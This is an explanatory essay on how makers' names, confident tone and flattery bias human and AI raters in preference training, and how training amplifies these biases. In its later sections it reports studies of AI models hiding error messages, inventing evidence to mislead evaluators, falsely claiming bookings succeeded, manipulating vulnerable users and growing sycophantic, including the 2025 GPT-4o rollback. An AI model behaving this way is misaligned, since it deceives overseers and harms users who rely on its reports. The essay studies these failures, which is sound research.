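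A winemaker who tried to copy the favourite wine from the priced tastings would make the same mistake, because the price tag made it the favourite.

### When every answer carries the same name

Developers often ask raters to compare several answers from one assistant. If the name adds the same bonus b to each answer, the bonus drops out of the comparison:

(r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b) = r₁ − r₂.

If Alder's name makes every answer slightly more pleasant, raters who see it above both answers should choose as they would with it hidden. Alder's users also get that pleasure whichever answer Alder gives, so it is no reason to train Alder to give one answer rather than another.

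The bonus from a maker's name doesn't cancel when the answers come from different makers. The preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model, contains answers from a pool of 22 models (Parikh, 2026, *How Language Models Learn Taste*). If raters could see the names, the better-known models could gain an advantage. The bonus can also fail to cancel when scores have a maximum. If two answers deserve 9.5 and 8 out of 10 and the name adds a point to each, the better one can only rise to 10, and the gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.

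The name's effect also fails to cancel if it is larger for some kinds of answer than for others. Suppose Alder's name adds 0.6 to the scores of answers that state a firm conclusion, because people trust Alder to be right, but only 0.2 to the scores of answers that admit doubt. Two answers that score equally when the name is hidden would then differ by 0.4 when it is shown, and raters would prefer the firm one about 60% of the time. The reward model would learn to favour firm conclusions even though every answer came from Alder.

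There is some evidence of uneven effects like this. For example, the "Expert" label described at the start helped AI-written financial advice much more than advice in the experts' own style.

AI judges show the pattern more clearly. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three AI models to score the writing in four of his own texts out of 10. He changed only the filename, which named a person, an AI model or no author, and collected 10,944 scores. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored a text "from Chen" only 0.05 points lower than the same text "from Sergey". But it scored Chen 0.24 points higher for an answer to an exam question and 0.35 lower for an extract from a book for general readers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, and the book extract 0.56 points lower.

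If two answers carry the same name, comparing them cancels only the part of the label effect that is the same for every text. By Popov's rough estimate, this shared part made up 57% of the variation in label effects for GPT-6.1 Sol and 62% for Gemini, but only 19% for Claude. These figures are unreliable because they come from only four texts, although a second study, with 90 AI-written texts, also found effects that depended on the document. Less of the label effect may remain in ordinary preference data, because two answers to one prompt are more alike than an exam answer and a book extract.

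The part that doesn't cancel may be worth keeping. If Alder's users will see its name and enjoy firm answers more because of it, blind ratings would miss that. But the name may increase their enjoyment by stopping them from checking for mistakes. The preference would then harm them, even though the log-odds would be the same.

### What blinding throws away

One objection to blinding is that users do see the source, so a blind rating measures an experience that few of them have. Klesel and Messer note that companies advertise differences in performance through names such as "pro", "mini" and "flash", which probably shape what users expect before they type anything. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers about digital circuits from GPT, Gemini and Claude. The sources were shown because students normally know which one they are using.

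The source can also be part of what the user wants, as with a message of comfort. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI, and some got the other kind of partner. The AI's advantage over human partners came mainly from people who had wanted an AI. The AI's conversations contained about as much empathy when people hadn't chosen it as when they had, so the difference was in how people experienced them. People who choose an AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't, so the result can't be attributed to the label alone.

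Hiding the source can reward false statements, because a rater who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote an answer can't mark down its claims of concern as untrue. Raters of an emotional-support assistant should therefore know that an AI wrote the answers. They don't need to know which company made the AI. As long as an AI wrote every answer, any general liking or dislike of AI will mostly cancel out.

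A rater might also use the maker's name as evidence about things she can't check, such as the right dose of a medicine. It seems sensible to trust the assistant with the better record, but the developer can measure that record directly with accuracy tests, and a rater who relies on the name will credit the assistant's wrong doses as much as its right ones. A reference book would be more useful to her. Any medical sources the answer cites should stay visible, because they are part of the text and the trained assistant can learn to cite them.

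### Ways to collect the labels

Developers could show raters the names at random and record when they did so. Or they could train on ratings made without names and measure the effect of names with a separate group of raters.

| Method | What it tells the developer about the name | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all names | Nothing | Misses value that depends on the source |
| Show names at random and record them | How much the name adds, and to which kinds of answer | Training depends on separating the effects correctly |
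| Train on blind labels and test names separately | The same, from a smaller sample | Costs extra ratings that don't go into training |

With random names, the developer can estimate the quality of the text and the effect of the name together. One simple model is

log-odds that answer 1 wins = r₁ − r₂ + b(s₁ − s₂),

where s is 1 if an answer carries the famous name and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the developer would find that r₁ − r₂ is 0 and b is 0.49, and would train on the r values alone. If the name helps firm answers more than doubtful ones, the model needs a separate b for each kind. A developer who leaves that out will still credit some of the name's effect to the text.

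A developer can test the effect of names without lying by showing each answer's true maker to a random half of the raters and no name to the rest. This measures how much a maker's name adds to the ratings of its own answers. Testing whether Alder's name would help Birch's answers as much would require false labels. Raters who knew that some labels were false might ignore all of them, so the experimenters would probably have to wait until afterwards to explain the deception.

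A separate test doesn't need to be large to detect an effect as big as the one in the example. If 1,000 people each judge one pair of answers that tie in blind ratings, and 620 of them choose the named answer, the 95% confidence interval for the label effect is about 0.36 to 0.62. With 100 people and the same percentage, it would be about 0.09 to 0.89. Comparing the effect across several kinds of answer would take more people.

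For most tasks, the best choice seems to be to hide the makers' names from the people who label training data and to test the effect of names separately. The training data then doesn't rely on a statistical correction, and the developer still finds out whether hiding names leaves out something that users care about. If the test shows that a name makes people prefer firm answers, the developer can tell users and ask whether they approve before deciding whether to train on that preference.

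### How much do names affect human raters?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment in which people rated the same AI answers labeled with the true model name, a false one or none. The 62% in the example is invented, and the real figure could be close to 50%. The students in *Human-AI Interaction* always knew the names, so that study can't show how they would have judged the answers blind.

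*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) showed people texts with correct, swapped or no "human" and "AI" labels, and found that they strongly preferred texts labelled "human", even when the label was wrong. The same design would suit a test of model names. Famous names can also affect experts. Popov cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which academic referees rated a paper as more novel, more relevant and more clearly written when it had a Nobel prizewinner's name on it. A model's name might have a similar effect, but people have had decades to learn to respect the Nobel prize, while some AI models keep the same name for only a few months.

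Some labels seem to have little effect on what people believe. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, report that a model's power to persuade doesn't depend on which country people think it comes from. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, support for a policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale after a chat with a labeled AI, and by 12.6 points after a chat with an unlabeled one. But labels could still affect ratings, because people may find a source more pleasant without agreeing with it more.

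In an experiment, Kosch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would study their webcam image and choose word puzzles to suit them, and told others that they would get no help. People who thought they had the AI's help rated their own performance higher, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many errors they made. If a model's name affects ratings in the same way, a developer who showed raters the name would record an improvement that wouldn't appear in performance tests.

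### AI judges

Researchers have tested how AI judges respond to model names. The results are directly relevant to training on AI-generated preference labels, but they aren't evidence about how people would respond.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names and with two sets of swapped names. Saraf and colleagues report that labels moved votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points and ratings of particular qualities by up to 12. The largest change they describe in detail is about 42 points. Claude picked its own posts as best 47% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18% under Gemini's.

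Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests. They also changed all three names at once, so a post could have lost votes because its own label got worse or because a rival's label got better.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises the study on other grounds. The blog posts differed in style and quality, and a judge might recognise its own writing. The labels were also real names, so a judge that favours "Claude" could be favouring itself or responding to Claude's reputation. These objections give good reason to doubt the study's explanation of why the votes changed, but weaker reason to doubt that the labels changed them, because the posts stayed the same.

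Chae and colleagues avoided differences in style by using no generated text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of events or characters. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher scores, but this preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

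The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not it was true. So a label can affect an AI judge without a brand's reputation behind it. When the researchers repeated the test on full research proposals, the effect again wasn't uniform, as the "own" label raised novelty ratings but lowered feasibility ratings.

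In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings from four AI judges of their agreement with statements on 24 social and political topics. Without labels, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement more than any other label, including the names of AI models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. In this case, the label meant that the judge was no longer assessing only the argument.

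### Bias that remains when names are hidden

AI judges favour their own answers even when the names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising American doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without names. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answer quality can't explain the difference, because the judges were all ranking the same answers.

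The researchers repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with names showing. This reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by 0.09 places, or about 8%, so names were not the main cause of that preference.

This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues, who found that judges showed no clear preference for their own work in blind tests but that labels had a strong effect. The difference may arise because the judges in their main experiment saw only ready-made sentences, while the medical judges read full answers that each model had written in its own style. If an AI judge favours its own way of writing, that preference would show up in the medical study but not in Chae and colleagues' story study. The labels also differed, because "your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, while a model's name does so only if the judge recognises the name as its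 own.

A person who uses one assistant every day might also come to prefer its style, even without seeing its name. The misattribution argument doesn't apply to that preference, because the style is in the text and a new assistant can reproduce it. But the preference doesn't show that the style helps users. Among the medical judges, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished the review by doctors that could show whether longer answers were better.

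Blinding can prevent one kind of error in AI judges, but it doesn't stop them from favoring familiar writing. Using judges from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, might reduce that preference, provided the companies' models don't all favor the same kinds of writing.

### Would raters notice the influence of a name?

Developers can't find out how much a name matters just by asking raters, because raters may not know why they chose an answer. *Aligning to Illusions*, by Wenbin Wu, tested this with 50 people who compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

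One participant chose an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the Moon and the Sun. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

This effect, called choice blindness, doesn't mean that the original choices were random. The page where people gave their reasons didn't show the two answers side by side, so they had to remember which one they had picked. Some gave reasons that matched their original choice without noticing the swap, and 40% showed some awareness that something was wrong. But if a rater can sincerely defend an answer she rejected, we can't rely on her to tell us whether a famous name influenced her.

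A name is also most likely to matter when the choice is close. An extra 0.49 in log-odds raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, but only from 95% to about 97%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs made the reward models lose nearly all of their useful signal, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less harm. A name would change far fewer close choices, but all in the same direction.

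Neither a reward model's accuracy nor the raters' explanations would reliably reveal whether brand names had affected the ratings. Reversing 10% of all labels at random lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. To detect the effect, the developer would have to compare ratings made with and without the names.

### Does hiding brands produce an assistant without brand preferences?

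Hiding an answer's maker from raters may not stop the trained assistant from favouring some brands when people ask it what to buy, because those brand names still appear inside answers. Removing the names from the preference data may not stop this either.

Parikh asked 102 language models about brands in 42 product and service categories. The models usually said Nike when he asked them to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when he asked them to recommend one and then pick. The most common brand changed between the two questions in 26 of the 42 categories, mostly from a market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand, such as from Chrome to Firefox or from Starbucks coffee to Stumptown.

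Parikh then examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy chose from a short list that included the market leader and the brand that the larger group of models preferred. Training on examples of good answers mostly left the choice unchanged. Preference training with DPO then raised the chance of picking the preferred brand over the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet in about 260,000 pairs of answers used to train two of the models, he found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that recommended one of those brands.

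The brands must have come from somewhere else, probably the earlier training on large amounts of text. Before any preference training, Tulu 3 completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. Parikh suspects that preference training taught the models a general idea of what a good answer is like, and that certain brands fit it better. Choices that didn't involve brands changed too. When he asked one model to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% before any of the later training to 67% after DPO.

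AI systems provided most of the judgments in this preference data, so Parikh's results don't show that blind human ratings would have the same effect. In one test, DPO moved Tulu 3 about 8 points towards the brands recommended by GPT-4o, which had judged its data, although Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that did the judging. The three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training method. One model's generated answers changed only during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO, although its probabilities had changed earlier. Still, the results are good evidence that preference training can change an assistant's brand recommendations even when the data hardly mentions brands.

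Chu and Hou (2026) found in *Incumbent Advantage* that assistants choose the well-known brand when nothing else distinguishes the products. They gave three models a list of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, all with the same price, rating and description. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 10% expected if names didn't matter.

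Small differences in rating or price cancelled this advantage. In comparisons of two products, an invented brand won half the time if its customer rating was just 0.075 stars higher or its price was 7.3% lower. Across the main set of trials, the brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in ranking, while price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4%. Those percentages depend on how much the researchers varied each feature, so they don't measure how much brands matter in real shops. With the smallest rating lead, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude.

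Parikh's models moved away from market leaders, while Chu and Hou's kept choosing the famous brand, but these results are compatible. Brooks and Firefox have good reputations that a model can learn about from its training text, whereas Chu and Hou's invented brands had no reputation. Choosing a known product over an unknown one that looks identical may even be good advice, because only the known brand has a record. It becomes bad advice if the assistant treats fame as proof of quality when better evidence is available.

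Chu and Hou also found that a seller can create false evidence. When they added claims such as an invented clinical trial to the unknown brand's description, the brand won 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without them. The invented trial had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. Blinding raters would not prevent this, because the assistant reads the claim in the product's description after training.

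To avoid unwanted brand preferences, a developer therefore has to test the finished assistant as well as the raters. One test is to swap the names in a product list, keeping everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation follows the name or the product. Another is to add an unsupported claim and check whether the assistant asks for evidence.

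## What happens when an AI is rewarded for the impression it makes?

A brand name adds a limited amount to people's enjoyment. A cheap wine may taste better when served from a famous bottle, but the host can't keep improving the bottle. Training an AI on ratings removes that limit. The process makes higher-rated answers more likely, whatever raised their ratings, and then repeats with the new answers. If raters like a confident first sentence and being told that they asked a good question, the assistant learns to write both.

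Some of these changes improve an answer's substance, or what it does for the user apart from its presentation. Others improve only its impression, or how good it seems to the person judging it. A single rating combines substance and impression.

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to spend on an assistant. Each unit spent on substance makes the answers 1 point better for the user and raises their rating by 1 point. Each unit spent on impression raises the rating by 1.5 points. If x units go into impression,

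rating = (10 − x) + 1.5x = 10 + 0.5x.

Training on ratings therefore puts all ten units into impression, for a rating of 15 instead of 10. Whether that is good for the user depends on v, the benefit she gets from each rating point of impression:

benefit = (10 − x) + 1.5vx.

| Value of a rating point of impression (v) | Benefit with all ten units in substance | Benefit with all ten in impression |
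|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |

A developer who could measure substance and impression separately could reward substance plus v times impression, but would have to choose v. The break-even value is two thirds, where 1.5v equals 1. A hedonist would set v at 1 if every rating point of impression were a point of extra pleasure with no later harm. Someone who thinks the extra points are only a mistake would set it at 0. A developer who trains on raw ratings has in effect set v at 1, perhaps without noticing the choice.

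### Why impressions may lose their value

The break-even also depends on how easily the assistant can impress people. If training taught it to gain 3 rating points per unit, the break-even would fall to one third. At v = 0.4, the user would then get 12 points of benefit, so a skilled flatterer would be better for her than a clumsy one. This is hard to believe, and the most likely explanation is that v falls as the assistant gets better at impressing people.

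People's trust in a confident tone depends on how often confident answers have been right. Suppose an assistant sounds sure in 60 of its 100 answers, and 57 of those are right. It sounds hesitant in the other 40, and 20 of those are right. If training then makes it sound sure every time without changing the content, a reader who relies on the confident tone will be misled 23 times in 100 instead of 3. Once she notices, the tone will stop reassuring her, and she will also have lost the hesitant tone that warned her which answers were less reliable.

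When raters compare two assistants and both become equally charming, each still wins half the time, so neither developer gains votes. But if both developers moved all their effort into impression to get there, their users would get 6 points of benefit instead of 10 at v = 0.4. Voters in the study of blind Arena votes became more likely to reject both answers as AI systems improved, and users may similarly get used to charm and flattery.

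Hidden failures are more serious because they can make v negative. For example, a traveller is pleased to read that her flight is booked and gives the answer a high rating. If there is no booking, she finds out at the airport and loses far more than her earlier pleasure was worth.

A developer who measures v on current answers could therefore badly misjudge it for future ones. Suppose the first three units of impression are worth 0.9 per rating point to the user, and the next seven only 0.2. A developer who tested only the first three would predict a benefit of 13.5 from putting everything into impression, but the actual benefit would be 4.05 + 2.1 = 6.15. Putting three units into impression and the rest into substance would give the user 11.05, more than putting everything into either one.

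### When a good impression helps

Rewarding an AI a little for the impression it makes could help people a lot. Feeling understood is much of what a grieving person wants from a message, so an answer that feels kind has already helped a good deal. Confidence can also help people act. A nervous student may start her essay because an assistant was cheerful about her plan, much as golfers putted better with a club they trusted.

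Presentation can also make the substance more useful. Suppose the right treatment gives 10 points of benefit to any patient who follows it. If a plain answer persuades half of them and a warm, clear one persuades 70%, the better presentation adds an average of 2 points of benefit per patient. But if the treatment is wrong and does 10 points of harm, the same presentation adds 2 points of harm. Persuasive confidence is therefore good for users when it rises and falls with the accuracy of the advice. Ratings will encourage that only if raters can tell good advice from bad.

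### What raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts, mostly written by AI, while another group scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and much more than factual errors did.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make AI models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Training an assistant on the crowdworkers' judgments would penalize caution that had made its answers more accurate.

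Scores for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this may be because better answers sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had similar quality scores. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

Raters may also see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one of its examples, an AI installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results. The AI can add a command that hides error messages, so when the log is blank, the rater doesn't know whether the AI skipped the installation or hid a failure.

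With invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure. The two ways of working then compare as follows:

reporting errors: seems worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5, and is worth 0.5

hiding errors: seems worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (0.2 × −6) = 2.4, and is worth 0.

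Training would teach the AI to hide errors. A rater would give the honest method the higher score only if they thought that more than five in six blank logs hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an AI gets a better score by making the rater overestimate its performance more. They contrast this with overjustification, in which the AI corrects the rater's doubts in a way that makes its real performance worse. They give the example of a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant might similarly bury a simple result under pages of evidence that it had been careful.

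"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if an AI earns the top rating and the AI that is really best would not, the top-rated one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also covers direct preference optimization, so training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. A training method that accounted for what the rater couldn't see found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where standard training had failed. In some situations, though, the ratings don't contain enough information to work out what the rater wants.

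### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

After a model was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers to questions about stories, but the answers were hardly more correct. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. For incorrect programs, the acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

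Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these figures and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the stories at all. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

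In terms of the ten units, substance earned the trained model almost nothing in the original experiment. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised one, so there was little to learn except persuasion. The repeat suggests that a model will put effort into substance when substance is rewarded. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

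### Why hiding the maker's name isn't enough

Wen and colleagues didn't tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. Hiding the source can't stop an invented statistic or a confident tone from swaying raters, because both are in the text they read.

Training also passes on impressions made by the text more reliably than the effect of a maker's name, because the reward model receives the text and can learn directly that raters favor a confident tone. The name can also appear in the text. Parikh found that AI companies' models recommend their own assistants.

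A text's charm can affect the new assistant's users as well as the raters, unlike the pleasure of seeing a brand name, so the developer has to decide whether that charm is good for users.

### Rewards from users

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which costs almost nothing to collect. A conversation contains clues about what will please that particular user.

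In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

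In another task, users talked about problems such as drug use as if to a therapist. Most rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The harm would barely show in an average over all users. The trained models also scored about as well as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

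Mixing in safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking.

Nobody knows how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues designed tasks in which they expected it to appear, so their experiment is better evidence that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group than of how often this happens in practice.

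### The 2025 sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had earlier said, in a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

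Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures how much people like a model can't show that training has made it sycophantic.

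OpenAI's account is an early assessment without measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The episode is still the best-documented case of the problem in a widely used product. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### Flattery, warmth and what users do next

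The best recent evidence about what flattery does to users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

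In three experiments with 2,405 people, some got replies that approved of what they had done in a personal conflict, and others got replies that did not.

| Setting | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" source | 801 | 43% | 21% |
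| Live chat about a conflict of their own | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The approving replies made people less willing to apologise, but people still rated them as better, trusted their source more and were keener to use it again. An assistant trained on these ratings would therefore learn to give approving replies.

The study measured people's intentions rather than whether they actually apologised, and it followed them through only one session. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, and it could be reasonable for them to be less willing to apologise. That objection is weaker for the imagined conflicts, because Cheng and colleagues took those from posts where the Reddit community had blamed the poster.

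Approval changed people's judgment whether the reply sounded friendly or mechanical. Neither the warm style nor the stated source significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth may therefore be fairly harmless if it doesn't change what the assistant tells people.

Training a model to be warmer may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes rewriting answers in a warmer style under instructions to preserve every fact. Models trained on these answers still became less reliable and more sycophantic. A developer who rewards warmth should therefore test accuracy again after training, even if every training example was accurate.

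*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at feedback from real users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. A small share of conversations had the potential to disempower people in ways they would regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People may judge such conversations poorly at the time, but the paper leaves open the possibility that they really want to hand over some decisions.

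*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) aims to explain how a preference like this grows in training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the main result: the direction of change depends on the covariance, among answers the model already gives, between endorsing the user's view and earning a high reward. If answers either endorse the user or don't, and a share p of them do, the covariance is

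p(1 − p) × (average reward when endorsing − average reward otherwise).

Sycophancy therefore starts to grow whenever answers that endorse the user receive more reward on average, even if many individual ones receive less. Suppose 30% of a model's answers endorse the user, and each receives 0.5 units more reward than the rest. Raters would produce that gap by choosing the endorsing answer only 62 times in 100. Under the earlier formula for the ideal assistant, the share of endorsing answers would rise to about 41% with β at 1, and to about 98% with β at 0.1, which lets training move further from the original model.

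### Rating the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. An assistant could see the price and features of three products, and a customer, played by another AI, had to ask it about them. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

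When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while the true score fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When customers instead rated the assistant after seeing a simulated result of the purchase, the true score rose above zero, and the assistant admitted that no television in the shop had 8K.

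The method works because the program that simulates the result has no access to the conversation. It may simulate the result wrongly, but the assistant can't cause those errors by being persuasive. Liang and colleagues also report an online study in which real people got better results, and were more satisfied, with assistants trained this way.

Their score excludes the pleasure of hearing that the perfect television is in stock, so the impression an AI makes has no value by definition. That seems reasonable for a shop, but for an assistant that comforts people, the same rule would leave out most of what they wanted.

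Delayed ratings also depend on the user finding out what happened. Someone who never apologised to her sister won't learn how an apology would have gone, and may still think a month later that the assistant was right. A longer delay also lets other causes affect the rating, such as the sister having a bad month for unrelated reasons.

A short delay before the rating can even make things worse. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the assistant's later messages after acting. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience at first and gave better ratings, so the assistant learned to play down the risks. The researchers admit the set-up was unrealistic, but a rating given after the first cigarette clearly comes too early to reflect the harm of smoking.

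When someone can check a result directly, the developer can base the reward on that check instead of on an opinion. For example, a developer can easily compare the claim "your flight is booked" with the booking system's record. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct work. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people much less often.

Checks can also miss errors. In the main programming experiment, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. More thorough checks require more resources, and for many requests, such as advice about a marriage, no agreed check exists.

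### Rating after disclosure

A developer could also tell raters how an answer had impressed them, then ask them to rate it again. This applies the disclosure test to training data. If a feature of the writing raises ratings by 1.5 points before disclosure and 0.6 afterwards, 40% of its effect remains. The developer could use 0.4 as a rough estimate of v and, since this is below the break-even of two thirds, give that feature less weight.

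A general warning probably won't be enough. The warning labels described at the start only slightly lowered ratings of a flattering chatbot's responses and didn't reduce its influence. Raters would need specific facts, such as "the booking failed" or "this answer left out your sister's side of the story".

The estimate would also share the disclosure test's weaknesses, since explaining a harmless comfort to people can spoil it, and people can still enjoy flattery after it has been explained to them.

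Telling raters the missing facts also takes about as much work as checking outcomes, because somebody has to find those facts first. A developer could do this for a random sample of answers and use the results to decide how far to trust the ordinary ratings for each kind of request.
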